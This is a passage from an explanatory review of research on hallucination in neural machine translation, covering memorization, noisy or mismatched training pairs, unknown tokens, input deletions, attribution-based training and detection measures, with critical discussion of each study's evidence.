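Raunak and colleagues looked for the cause in the sentence that received the extra word. They started from Vitaly Feldman's theory of long-tailed data, in which many training examples resemble no others. A model can't work out the right answers to these examples from the rest of the data, so it has to memorize them. They proposed that memorized sentences are the most likely to produce hallucinations when the input changes.

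To measure memorization, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, compared models that had trained on an example with models that had not:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \sim A(S \setminus i)}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here $S$ is the training set, $S \setminus i$ is $S$ without example $i$, $A$ is the training procedure, and $h$ is a model it produces. Training involves random choices, so each term is the share of repeated runs in which the model gives the right answer $y_i$ for the input $x_i$. A value near 1 means models get the example right only if they have trained on it. A value near 0 can mean they get it right anyway, or that they never learn it.

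A translation is rarely just right or wrong, so Raunak and colleagues replaced the two probabilities with average scores for overlap with the reference. Suppose six of ten models were trained on a sentence pair, and their translations score 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.8, an average of 0.95. The other four models' translations score 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, an average of 0.1. The memorization value of the pair is then 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85.

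They trained only ten models, each on a random 101,000 of 160,000 German–English pairs from translated talks. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 to 4,000 models per dataset in their work on images. With 2,000 models, Feldman and Zhang's formula for the expected error guarantees a typical error of at most 0.05 in each value. With ten, the bound is about 0.9, which is useless for a quantity between 0 and 1. However, this kind of noise mostly mixes weakly memorized sentences in with strongly memorized ones, so it should hide a difference between the two groups more often than create one.

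Unusual sentences had the highest values. "Mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", translated in the reference as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble", scored 0.94, and a line about adding even and odd numbers scored 0.61.

Raunak and colleagues compared the 100 most strongly memorized sentences with 100 random ones. For the words to add, they drew 30 from the 100 most common. They ran the comparison three times, with memorization values based on chrF (which compares short runs of characters), on BLEU and on exact matches of the whole sentence.

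| Basis of the memorization value | Memorized: sentences that failed | Memorized: hallucinations in total | Random: sentences that failed | Random: hallucinations in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 51 | 431 | 1 | 1 |
| BLEU | 42 | 180 | 2 | 2 |
| Exact match | 8 | 30 | 4 | 5 |

Both groups received the same 30 words, so the words alone can't explain the difference. In the chrF version, each group had at most 3,000 insertions (100 sentences times 30 words). At least 14 percent of them caused a hallucination in the memorized group, compared with about one in 3,000 in the random group. The 51 memorized sentences that failed did so with eight or nine of the 30 words on average. Even in these sentences, most of the added words caused no hallucination, so the choice of word matters too, but much less than the choice of sentence.

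The exact-match result is weak, because chance could easily produce a difference of eight failures against four in groups of 100. The measure also ranks the sentences poorly, since it counts only perfect translations and, with ten models, can take only a few values. Two further checks using BLEU support the stronger results. Hallucinations became more frequent as the researchers raised the minimum memorization value from 0 to 0.9. When they used only sentences that at least four of the ten models had not seen, for which the estimates are better, the random group produced no hallucinations.

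A more serious problem is that the groups differed in other ways. The researchers did not match them for length or form, and several of the memorized examples are very repetitive. If an added word makes the system translate "mjam" as "yum" instead of "gobble", the two translations share only punctuation. A wrong choice for one word could therefore be counted as a hallucination. The model was small, with 42 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the test used only sentences from the training data.

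Attention also differed between the groups. Its entropy, which measures how widely the decoder spreads attention over the source, averaged 1.85 for memorized sentences and 2.70 for random ones. The last source token received 35 percent of the attention in memorized sentences and 25 percent in random ones. Earlier studies had found similarly narrow attention in hallucinated translations, so Raunak and colleagues take this as further evidence of a link. But entropy is also lower for short sentences, because they have fewer tokens to attend to, and the comparison did not control for length.

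### Rare words in the sentence itself

The added words were all common, but rarity may still have played a part, because memorized sentences tend to contain rare words. In *Memorisation Cartography*, Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023) computed memorization values for five million sentence pairs, one million each from English into German, Dutch, French, Spanish and Italian. They trained 40 Transformers per language pair, each on a random half of the data. Values from 20 models correlated at 0.94 with values from the other 20, so the estimates are much more stable than ten models could provide.

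The memorization value tended to be higher when the rarest token in the reference translation was rarer, with a rank correlation of −0.46 between the token's frequency and the value (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation). The value also rose with how finely the tokenizer had split the source words (0.40) and, less strongly, with source sentence length (0.26). These factors overlap, since a long sentence has more chances to contain a rare word. Models could learn pairs with rare tokens in training, but were much less likely to predict such pairs if they had not seen them.

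This suggests that rarity leads to hallucination indirectly: rare words make a translation hard to infer from other sentences, so the model memorizes it, and a small change to the input then triggers a hallucination. This explanation is not established, because each step rests on a correlation, and nobody in these studies varied the rare words in a sentence while holding everything else fixed.

Dankers and colleagues also repeated the insertion test on English–Dutch models, using 1,000 sentences, more than 300 tokens and four positions. Hallucinations tended to occur on sentences with higher memorization values, but only when the models had trained on those sentences. So a sentence's fragility depends on how the model learned it in training, and isn't a fixed property of the sentence. This limits how far the 51 failures reported by Raunak and colleagues can be generalized, since most sentences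 that people want translated are not in the training data.

Deleting the memorized sentences from the training data would not solve the problem. Dankers and colleagues trained models without selected groups of sentence pairs and found that the strongly memorized pairs were generally the most useful. Leaving them out tended to lower translation quality and make hallucinations more frequent. This agrees with Feldman's theory, in which a memorized example helps the model with similar rare cases. Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, had objected that Raunak and colleagues assumed the theory held for translation without testing it. The objection is fair, but the contrast between memorized and random sentences doesn't depend on whether memorization is useful.

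### Mismatched training pairs

Models also hallucinate on unaltered sentences, and Raunak and colleagues investigated a different cause for these hallucinations. Training collections gathered from the web contain sentence pairs that are not translations of each other. The researchers added 21,000 such mismatched pairs, arranged in four different patterns, to the 160,000 pairs from talks. They trained one model on each mixture and one on the clean data, and checked by hand how the models translated 21 German sentences from the collection that had supplied the mismatched pairs.

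| Bad pairs in the training data | Result for the 21 sentences | BLEU on the ordinary test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations | 33.65 |
| 21,000 German sentences, each with its own unrelated English sentence | 7 hallucinations | 33.75 |
| 21,000 German sentences that share 21 unrelated English sentences | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them copied from the training data | 33.26 |
| The 21 German sentences, each with 1,000 different unrelated English sentences | 16 oscillatory hallucinations | 34.03 |
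| The 21 German sentences, each with one wrong English sentence, repeated 1,000 times | All wrong translations learned by heart | 33.89 |

The kind of noise largely determined the kind of failure. The model produced repeated phrases when a German sentence had a thousand conflicting translations. When thousands of German sentences shared a few translations, it gave one of those translations for German sentences it had never seen. This model translated a sentence about an unpleasant situation that "we" want to avoid in future as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this".

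The models that had never seen the 21 sentences had learned from the bad pairs to falsely associate a type of text with unrelated English. Rare tokens are not needed to explain this. The ordinary test set came from talks, a different type of text, and its BLEU scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the fault. The effect was weaker from English to German, where the model with 1,000 conflicting translations per sentence repeated itself on 10 of the 21 sentences and the model with shared translations hallucinated on only two. Bad pairs made up about 12 percent of the data and the sample was only 21 sentences, so the experiment shows that noise can cause hallucinations but not how many it causes in practice.

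Such faults can pass from one system to the next, because developers often train translation models on the output of other models. Raunak and colleagues had their English-to-German models translate a million English sentences, as developers do to create extra training data. An automatic filter flagged 7,280 likely hallucinations from the model trained on shared translations, but only three from the model trained on conflicting ones. The filter detects repeated outputs much better than repetition within an output, so three is surely an undercount.

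In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) later examined this inheritance in larger systems. They trained large "teacher" models on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs and smaller "student" models on the teachers' translations, a common way to make a fast system. They compared the students with models of the same size trained directly on the original pairs. The students translated better on average but produced 31 percent more oscillatory hallucinations. The increase varied widely between languages, and there was none from Polish to English. The students also produced about 14 percent more translations that were repeated for at least five different sources, which the researchers use as a sign of detached hallucination.

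Dankers and Raunak briefly trained the teachers further on 500,000 pairs that the teachers already translated confidently and almost exactly like the reference. Students of these teachers produced 59 percent fewer oscillatory hallucinations, while further training on random pairs brought no reduction. These experiments added no words to the input, but they indicate that memorization and hallucination are not confined to models trained on 160,000 sentences.

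### One character or word removed

Removing a letter creates an unfamiliar string without adding an irrelevant word to the input. *Rare but Severe Neural Machine Translation Errors Induced by Minimal Deletion* (Shi, Grissom and Trinh, 2022) tested such deletions systematically for English and Chinese. Its Transformers were trained on one million or ten million sentence pairs from United Nations documents. They read and wrote single characters, so a misspelled English word reached them as a new sequence of extremely common letters.

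Shi and colleagues started from 2,000 test sentences and kept those with a translation score above 0.5 BLEU (out of 1). They removed each character in turn from these sentences, and in a second experiment each word. If a translation's score fell below 0.1, they inspected it by hand. Often the model had only mistranslated the damaged word, which they did not count as severe. For example, "occupational heath" became the Chinese for "occupational ethics".

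They used that label only for three kinds of error. The model might fail to produce readable Chinese, as when "Christian PeaceAction Groups" came out as "Christian Peaction Groups". It might leave out a large part of the sentence. Or it might produce a detached hallucination, as when it translated "Maternal breastfeeding", with the first letter removed, as a phrase about raising funds for United Nations peacekeeping operations.

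| Direction and training pairs | Severe errors after removing a character | Severe errors after removing a word |
|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese, 1 million | 18 of 14,722 (0.12%) | 8 of 2,521 (0.32%) |
| English to Chinese, 10 million | 33 of 30,079 (0.11%) | 9 of 4,945 (0.18%) |
| Chinese to English, 1 million | 6 of 11,093 (0.05%) | 8 of 6,666 (0.12%) |
| Chinese to English, 10 million | 1 of 14,031 (0.007%) | 10 of 8,461 (0.12%) |

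The percentages in the table are shares of all deletions, so they are not directly comparable with the 73 percent of Agarwal and colleagues, which is the share of sentences that failed at least once in about 1,200 attempts. The smaller English-to-Chinese model was tested on 351 sentences, with about 42 character deletions each. Its 18 severe errors came from at most 18 of those sentences, or 5 percent. Its error rate per attempt, 0.12 percent, is close to the minimum of 0.11 percent estimated above for the 2018 system, although the models, the languages and the definition of an error all differ.

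In the English-to-Chinese models, removing a character led to unrelated output in 3 of 44,801 cases, and removing a word did so in 7 of 7,466, a rate about 14 times as high. If unfamiliar strings were the main cause of detached hallucinations, removing characters should have had the higher rate, because removing a word leaves the remaining words intact. Ten unrelated outputs are too few for a precise ratio, and removing a word also takes away more information, which in a two-word title is half the sentence. But the models evidently handled most unfamiliar spellings.

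The models produced unreadable outputs because they had learned to copy from training data in which United Nations translators sometimes left English names unchanged in Chinese text. With the larger training set, which contained more such names, the number of unreadable outputs after character deletions rose from 10 to 33, over about twice as many deletions. When Shi and colleagues removed all pairs with English letters on the Chinese side from the smaller set, these errors disappeared and overall quality hardly changed. As with the mismatched pairs of Raunak and colleagues, the damaged input triggered a behavior the model had learned from its data.

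Hallucination therefore doesn't require a rare added token or an unfamiliar string, and the same small change can be harmless in one sentence and disastrous in another. But a token without usable meaning may be more harmful than an ordinary one. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) inserted either UNK or the frequent word "e" into the same Romanian sentences, and UNK did far more damage, especially when inserted near the beginning.

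## Unknown tokens in a Romanian–English translation model

Joël Tang, Marina Fomicheva and Lucia Specia compared UNK with "e" in *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution*. They noticed that a Romanian–English model did worst on sentences with unknown tokens, tested whether such a token could cause the failure by itself, and then trained the model further to make it hallucinate less.

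### The sentences and the model

Their sentences came from *MLQE-PE* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020), a dataset built for programs that predict translation quality. It includes 10,000 Romanian sentences of 50 to 150 characters from Wikipedia, translated with a standard Transformer. At least three professional translators rated each translation from 0 to 100. If the ratings were more than 30 points apart, another translator's rating replaced the most divergent one.

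Nobody had marked the hallucinations, so Tang, Fomicheva and Specia used the ratings instead. They labelled 567 sentences with ratings below 25 as hallucinated and 3,134 with ratings above 85 as sound, and left out several thousand in between. They describe the first group as the lowest quality band, but the translators' guidelines reserved 0 to 10 for incorrect translations and used 11 to 29 for translations with a few correct keywords but a different overall meaning. The hallucinated group therefore probably includes some translations that are very bad but not hallucinated, though the researchers found clear hallucinations when they read a sample.

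Some of the mistranslations are drastic. A sentence about a man who sued the forgers of his work in 1936 became "B6 - B6 - B6", with the string repeating. Another, about the journalist Ludmila Gorbul founding a periodical called "Cugetul", became a statement that part of an EU directive "is to apply". A third described the villagers of Livadia and the trains that stopped there, and the model produced "40 C.F.R. Part 63", a heading from American regulations on copper smelters. The Romanian sentence mentions a C.F.R. stop, named after the state railway, and in American law the same letters stand for the Code of Federal Regulations. The familiar abbreviation seems to have led the model to produce the text that usually surrounds it.

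Many of the other hallucinations read like EU documents. The training data listed for *wmt20-mlqe-ro-en*, a public copy of the model from the open-source project Inseq, include the proceedings of the European Parliament. When the model failed to translate a Wikipedia sentence, it apparently defaulted to the kind of text it had been trained on, much as the models of Raunak and colleagues did after training on mismatched pairs.

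Sentences with at least one unknown token had the lowest ratings, but this is only a correlation, and such sentences can be difficult for other reasons. One such sentence begins with "thumbleftupright=0.7", left over from the code that places a picture on a Wikipedia page, and continues with several French names. The model translated it as the title of an EU Council decision.

### Why a subword model still has unknown tokens

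Subwords nearly eliminate UNK for ordinary words, but it can still appear in the last step before translation. *Unsupervised quality estimation*, a set of instructions for running a similar system, gives the order of the steps. A program separates words and punctuation, applies the BPE merges, and then looks up each piece in a fixed dictionary. If a piece is not in the dictionary, the model receives UNK instead.

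The obvious kind of unknown token is a character that never occurred in the training text. In the sentence about "Cugetul", it is the first quotation mark. Quotation marks can be straight, curly, low („, the usual opening mark in Romanian) or angled («), and each form is encoded as a separate character. If the training text uses only one form, the others may be missing from the dictionary.

A piece can also be missing from the dictionary even when all its letters are common. In the toy example with "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", the second merge creates "lo", and the third turns every "lo" into "low", so "lo" never occurs by itself in the encoded training text. The new word "lot" becomes "lo", "t" and the end marker. If the developer compiled the dictionary from the encoded training text, it has no entry for "lo", and the model receives UNK instead.

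Word-level systems of 2014 replaced several percent of their training words with UNK, so the symbol had a well-trained embedding. But if a subword dictionary covers its whole training text, UNK never occurs in training and its embedding stays untrained. The insertion test would then insert an untrained embedding. This is a conjecture, because Tang, Fomicheva and Specia give no count of UNK in their training data. It would fit the finding of Araabi and colleagues that a model can train on text with randomly scattered UNK tokens without losing quality.

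Systems that read single characters have the same problem. In *Noisy UGC Translation at the Character Level*, Rosales Núñez, Wisniewski and Seddah (2021) used such systems to translate French social media posts into English. One system, char2char, treated all but the most frequent characters as unknown. Unknown characters led to what the researchers call "catastrophic translation failure", and the system could not even learn to copy text reliably. For example, it changed the user name "Cllaude468" to "Claudea64666".

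They addressed this by shortening the list of characters, which made the system far more robust without much loss on ordinary text. Although a shorter list makes more characters unknown, it probably helps because the removed characters then appear as UNK in the training text, so the model learns how to treat the symbol.

The proportion of unknown tokens at which translation suffers also depends on the tokenizer. *How Robust is Neural Machine Translation to Language Imbalance* (2022) compares multilingual systems whose tokenizers were trained on different proportions of English. When the tokenizer's training data was 99.999 percent English, 3.9 percent of Icelandic tokens and 4.3 percent of Danish tokens were unknown, and translation from English into both languages became noticeably worse. The paper suggests about 3.7 percent as a warning level. However, translation into Tamil and Greek got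 worse when the tokenizer split those languages almost into single characters, even with hardly any unknown tokens. All of these were output languages, so the warning level may not apply to unknown tokens in the input.

### UNK compared with a common token

For the insertion test, Tang, Fomicheva and Specia chose 200 sentences that had no unknown tokens and whose translations were rated at least 85. They inserted UNK at different positions in each sentence, then repeated this at the same positions with "e", a frequent Romanian token that means "is" as a word. They used BLEU to compare each new translation with the correct translation of the unaltered sentence.

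UNK lowered BLEU far more than "e" did. The drop was largest when UNK appeared near the beginning of the sentence, where BLEU fell to about 30, and it shrank as UNK came later.

This is better evidence that the token itself is at fault than anything in the earlier experiments. The sentence and the position are the same in both versions, so neither can explain the difference between UNK and "e". Every original word is also still there, so the model has lost no information about the sentence. In a natural sentence with an unknown character, however, UNK replaces something the model may have needed.

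It is less clear how many of the translations were hallucinations. If hallucinations scored 0 and all other translations scored 100, an average of 30 would mean that 70 percent were hallucinations. If the other translations scored only 60, because small changes of wording lower BLEU scores, the share would be 50 percent. If UNK damaged part of every translation, there might be no complete hallucinations.

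BLEU also complicates the effect of position. Take a translation of 20 words that is unchanged up to a certain point and afterwards has nothing in common with the original translation. The later the break, the higher the score:

| Unchanged words at the start | BLEU |
|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 18 |
| 10 of 20 | 46 |
| 15 of 20 | 73 |

If UNK always ruined the translation from its own position onward, the average scores would rise as UNK was inserted later, even though every insertion caused a failure. A late UNK leaves more of the translation usable, but the paper reports only average scores, which can't show whether it is also less likely to start a hallucination. That would require a count of failures at each position.

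The test does not establish the researchers' conclusion that the model isn't robust to rare words. UNK differs from "e" in being a special symbol as well as in being unfamiliar, and they did not try a rare token from the vocabulary. The test would be easy to extend because the model is public. Inseq's *Fairseq Ro-En NMT WMT20 MLQE* provides the version that produced the translations in the dataset. Researchers could replace "e" with a dozen frequent tokens and a dozen rare ones to check whether the damage increases with rarity.

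### The Estonian–English model

The researchers repeated the test with an Estonian–English model, which was more robust. *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes how both models were developed. The Estonian–English model had less than a quarter as much training data as the Romanian–English one.

| | Romanian–English | Estonian–English |
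|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 3.9 million | 880,000 |
| Average human rating | 68.8 | 64.4 |
| Lowest BLEU after inserting UNK | about 30 | about 50 |

Neither the amount of data nor the general quality of the translations can account for this. Tang, Fomicheva and Specia point out that the Romanian–English training data were noisier. Noise is a plausible cause, since Raunak and colleagues showed that mismatched pairs can cause hallucinations without changing the ordinary test score. But the two models also differ in source language and vocabulary, and possibly in how often UNK occurred in training. With only two models to compare, it is impossible to tell which difference matters. Training the Romanian–English model once on raw data and once on filtered data would test the noise explanation much better.

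The Estonian–English model also had trouble with unfamiliar words. Fomicheva and her co-authors cite an Estonian sentence saying that people fish Nile perch and kapenta, a small sardine, from Lake Tanganyika. The model translated it as "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri". When the researchers repeated the translation with parts of the network switched off at random, the model replaced the fish with a silver bullet, a carpenter and a coffin, among other things. The Estonian words consist of ordinary letters, so they probably reached the model as familiar pieces and not as UNK. Evidently, a model that handles one stray symbol fairly well can still mistranslate a sentence whose main nouns are all rare.

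### Harmless unknown characters, and rows of full stops

In a much larger system, unknown characters did little harm. Bogoychev, van der Linde and colleagues (2023), in *OpusCleaner and OpusTrainer*, trained French–English models on about 410 million sentence pairs, from which they had removed much of the noise. They then inserted emoji or random foreign characters into French news sentences and put the same characters at the matching places in the English references. The basic model's BLEU score fell from 40 to 35.8 with emoji and to 34.3 with random characters. Part of this drop occurred because the model left out practically all the inserted characters, which the references contained. The model must usually have still translated the rest of the sentence adequately.

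Leaving out an emoji is still an error, so Bogoychev and colleagues taught the model to copy unknown characters. They first let the tokenizer represent such a character as the bytes that encode it. There are only 256 byte values, so no character remains unknown. Then they added random characters to both sides of some training pairs, initially as separate sentences and later inside real ones. The copying scores in the table are chrF scores for the inserted characters alone.

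| Model | BLEU, plain text | BLEU, random characters | Copying, random characters | Copying, emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 40.0 | 34.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| With varied word splits, capitals and typos in training | 38.9 | 33.5 | 0.1 | 5.2 |
| The same, with bytes for unknown characters | 38.5 | 35.2 | 55.1 | 64.9 |
| The same, with sentences of random characters | 39.6 | 38.9 | 87.0 | 72.3 |
| The same, with random characters inside sentences | 39.2 | 41.5 | 92.0 | 80.7 |

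Using bytes alone produced about half of the improvement, and training on meaningless strings produced most of the rest. The models did not all train for the same length of time, so the small differences between rows mean little, but the jump in copying from zero to above 80 is far too large to be explained by training time. UNK evidently does not harm every model, and whether it does depends a lot on training.

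*Rare buggy translations when using Helsinki-NLP models*, a user's post on the forum of the model-sharing website Hugging Face, describes a messier case, in which two widely available models for Dutch and English occasionally ended a translation with a long row of full stops, often starting at an unknown token. One example was an English sentence about a paper that had introduced the need to establish "« colleges » of supervisors". The Dutch translation is correct as far as "the need to … a", and then nearly 200 full stops replace the rest. Dutch puts "establish" at the end of such a clause, so the translation broke off where the unknown mark « should have appeared.

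The model translated the same sentence correctly when ordinary quotation marks replaced « and », so the unknown marks did contribute to the failure. But the user found many other sentences in which the same marks caused no trouble, and at least one failure without any unknown token. That failure occurred on the Dutch for "Information document (*) No. . . ., as referred to", where the source already contains a short row of dots. When the user replaced the end with "to do something nice", the model translated the whole line correctly, including the dots.

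Two examples from one user cannot show how common the fault is, but they do show that an unknown token is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Similarly, common words disturbed some sentences and not others in 2018 and 2021. The row of full stops also resembles an oscillatory hallucination. After a decoder has written a dozen full stops in a row, another may well be the most probable continuation, whatever started the row.

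### Tracing the output back to the input

To find out what goes on inside the Romanian–English model, Tang, Fomicheva and Specia measured how much each input token influenced each output token. They used Integrated Gradients, a method that Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan published in 2017:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + a\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

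Here $x$ is the actual input, $F$ is the model's output, and $x'$ is a baseline without information. The baseline consists of a source sentence made of filler tokens and a translation containing only its start marker. As $a$ goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline to the real sentence. The integral averages how strongly the output changes with the $i$-th input number along this path. Adding up the results for all the numbers in a token's embedding gives the token's attribution score.

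In a good translation, each output word should depend mainly on a few source words. The researchers used entropy to measure how widely the attribution was spread over the source. The entropy averaged 3.51 for sound translations and 3.91 for hallucinated ones. If these values are in bits, they correspond to an even spread over about 11 and 15 tokens.

The two groups overlap heavily, because the standard deviation is about 0.5 in each. If both distributions are bell-shaped, a random token from a hallucinated translation would have higher entropy than a random token from a sound one only about 71 percent of the time. As with attention entropy, sentence length could account for some of the gap, and the paper reports no check for this.

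This result appears to be the opposite of what Raunak and colleagues found, which was unusually narrow attention in sentences prone to hallucination, but attention and attribution measure different things. Attention weights apply to the encoder's vectors, which already mix information from several words, while attribution traces influence back to the input tokens.

The researchers also trained a classifier to recognise hallucinated tokens from their attributions. It reached an F1 score of 0.61. Lacking better labels, they had marked every token in a hallucinated sentence as hallucinated, including any that were correct, so some of the classifier's apparent errors may be labelling errors. In good translations, the tokens it wrongly flagged were often word endings or common words such as "at" and "the". The researchers suspect that the translation model does rely mostly on the preceding English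 to produce such tokens, which is harmless in a good translation.

### Training the model to concentrate

If hallucinations come with widely spread attribution, then penalising the spread might prevent them. Tang, Fomicheva and Specia added a second term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lambda\,\mathcal{H}\big[\mathrm{IG}^*(X_{source})\big]$$

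The first term, cross-entropy, is the usual penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability. The second is the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ of the source attributions, averaged over all steps of the translation. The entropy term has a weight $\lambda$ of 5, chosen to make the two terms similar in size.

Computing the full integral at every training step would take too long, so they replaced it with a single gradient at the real input:

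$$\mathrm{IG}^*_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This shortcut can miss important tokens. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as an input number goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. If the baseline is 0 and the real input is 2, the average gradient along the path is ½, so the full method gives 2 × ½ = 1, the entire change in the output. The shortcut gives 0 because the gradient at 2 is 0.

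The penalty also doesn't specify which source tokens the model should use. A model could satisfy it by concentrating on the final full stop, and only the cross-entropy term discourages that.

They continued training the existing model with the new loss. As a control, they continued training another copy in the same way but with the ordinary loss. The dataset had no reference translations, so they used Google Translate to translate each English output back into Romanian and computed BLEU against the original sentence.

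| Sentences | Ordinary loss | With attribution term | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 7,000 | 28.90 | 38.25 | 9.35 |
| Hallucinated group | 10.71 | 24.46 | 13.75 |
| Sound group | 35.29 | 44.90 | 9.61 |

The gain in the hallucinated group is large, and the control shows that more training alone doesn't produce it. The gain of almost ten points in the last row is more surprising, because human raters had given the original translations of these sentences more than 85 points, so there should have been few hallucinations left to remove.

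The control model had probably become worse than the original. The paper prints only a few selected examples, but in one of them the original model translated a line about two politicians as "elected almost unanimously", and the control produced "in the free orchy's colleague a have almost all been elected". The table has no row for the original model, so some of the ten-point gain over the control may come from avoiding this decline rather than from improving on the original.

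Back-translation also introduces distortions. If a model leaves a Romanian word untranslated, Google Translate may return it unchanged, and the word then counts as correct. A literal translation is likely to return closer to the source than a free one of equal quality. Google Translate may also hide errors in the English by correcting them. Fomicheva and colleagues had professional translators correct the machine translations in the same dataset. These corrected versions could have served as better references, although they would have favoured the original model's wording wherever it was acceptable.

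The examples from the hallucinated group are more convincing than the scores. The control model's translation of the Gorbul sentence began with "(RO) Mr President", as in a parliamentary record, and placed her periodical in the EU's Official Journal. The model with the attribution term wrote, "In July 1996, the journalist Ludmila Gorbul founded regular publication on Romanian language." This translation omits the title "Cugetul", which stood next to the unknown quotation mark, but is otherwise about right.

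The new model still got most rare words wrong. The earlier model had turned the sentence about the Ottomans as administrators into a text about state aid. The new model recovered the subject but turned the peasants of Anatolia into "Turkish shores in Anatkind". In a sentence about the air attack Bodenplatte, it translated "Luftwaffe" as "we". In these cases the extra term made the output follow the source sentence again but did not teach the model what the unfamiliar words meant. The researchers did not report repeating the insertion test on the new model, so it is unknown whether it also withstands an inserted UNK.

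## What happens inside a translation model when it loses the source

When the Romanian–English model translated a sentence about a journalist as a line about an EU directive, it lost the source's content somewhere between input and output. The embeddings may hold too little information about the words, or the encoder may distort that information. The attention between decoder and encoder may concentrate on uninformative tokens. Or the decoder may rely on its own earlier words regardless of what the encoder supplies. Researchers have found some evidence for each possibility, though its quality varies.

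### Measuring the source contribution

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how far each output token depends on the source. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a prediction among the inputs:

1. The model's score for its most probable next token counts as 1, whatever its actual size.
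2. Each number in the last layer receives a share of that 1, in proportion to how much it raised the score. If three numbers contributed 3, 1 and −2, they receive three quarters, one quarter and nothing.
3. Each number passes its share back to the layer before by similar rules, and nothing gets lost on the way.
4. At the end, the source tokens $x_i$ and the output tokens $y_j$ that the decoder has already written hold all the shares.

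The shares $R_t$ for output token $t$ therefore add up to 1:

$$\sum_i R_t(x_i) + \sum_{j<t} R_t(y_j) = 1$$

The first sum is the source contribution. A value of 0.6 means that 60 percent of the prediction comes from the source sentence and 40 percent from the words already written. The value is always 1 for the first token, since the decoder has written nothing yet, and tends to fall as the translation gets longer.

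Voita and her co-authors then gave an English–French model the beginnings of unrelated French sentences, as if it had written them. The source contribution dropped sharply, even when the unrelated beginning was only one token long. This fits the idea that a hallucinating decoder relies too much on its own output. However, every word before the measured one was unrelated to the source, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model recovers after a single wrong word.

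Models also relied more on the source when they were trained on more sentence pairs. When the researchers replaced 10 percent of the source words in training with random ones, the model relied less on the source when its translation began with unrelated text. Doing the same to the target words had the opposite effect. A model apparently learns to rely less on whichever side is unreliable, so training on sources full of uninterpretable tokens might make it rely more on its own output. Agarwal and colleagues did reduce hallucinations by training on disturbed sources, but they added tokens and left the original words in place.

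### Low source contribution as a warning sign

*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) tested the measure on hallucinations that a model had produced without interference. The data came from *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022), for which professional translators labeled 3,415 suspicious German–English translations picked from more than a million. Dale and colleagues calculated the source contribution with ALTI+, which needs less computation than LRP, and averaged it over each translation.

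The table compares this average with the probability the model assigns to its translation and with LaBSE, a separate model that compares the meaning of sentences across languages. AUC is the percent chance that a random hallucination is scored as more suspicious than a random translation that isn't a hallucination, so guessing scores 50. Precision is the percentage of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the threshold is set to catch 90 percent of all hallucinations.

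| Warning sign | All hallucinations: AUC | All: precision | Fully detached: AUC | Fully detached: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low probability | 83.0 | 13.9 | 93.5 | 31.0 |
| Low source contribution | 84.9 | 12.5 | 98.7 | 67.4 |
| Low similarity (LaBSE) | 91.7 | 25.9 | 98.5 | 70.3 |

Low source contribution is an excellent sign of a fully detached hallucination but a poor sign of hallucinations in general. Dale and colleagues count 323 hallucinations in the data, or 9.5 percent of the translations. Flagging translations at random would therefore give a precision of 9.5 percent, not far below the 12.5 percent from flagging those with low source contribution.

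Source contribution is worse at detecting the milder types of hallucination. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) reports that its AUC is 98.2 for fully detached hallucinations, 73.8 for those that keep some of the source's content, and 71.4 for oscillatory ones. The measure is averaged over the whole translation, which hides a failure that affects only some of the words.

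### A contribution that stays the same

A prediction can also depend heavily on the source without reflecting its meaning. If the decoder draws on the source's full stop at every step, the source contribution may be high even though the translation is unrelated to the sentence.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, found something similar in an English–Chinese model. They altered 50,000 training sentences by misspelling words, capitalizing words or inserting a token at the beginning. They kept the cases where a reasonable translation changed into one that had almost no overlap with it, which gave 2,200 pairs of sound and hallucinated translations.

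The total source contribution was about 0.1 higher in the hallucinations, rather than lower. Xu and colleagues suggest that the earlier result differed because Voita and colleagues had forced unrelated words on the model instead of studying its own hallucinations. That can't be the whole explanation, because Dale and colleagues also studied a model's own hallucinations and found low totals in the fully detached ones. Xu's and Dale's groups used different measures and models, and Xu's group provoked its hallucinations by changing the input. Nobody has yet applied both measures to the same translations, so the disagreement is unresolved.

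The clearest difference was that the pattern of contributions hardly changed from one output token to the next. Xu and colleagues call this staticity. They average the contributions over stretches of one to three output tokens and calculate the cosine similarity between neighbouring stretches, which is 1 for identical patterns. Suppose three source tokens contribute 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 to one word and 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1 to the next. The similarity is

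$$\frac{0.7\cdot0.1 + 0.1\cdot0.7 + 0.1\cdot0.1}{0.7^2+0.1^2+0.1^2} \approx 0.29$$

The model has moved on to another source word, as it should. Staticity was higher in hallucinations than in the sound translations, by 3.2 standard deviations if the output was repetitive and by 2.2 if it was not.

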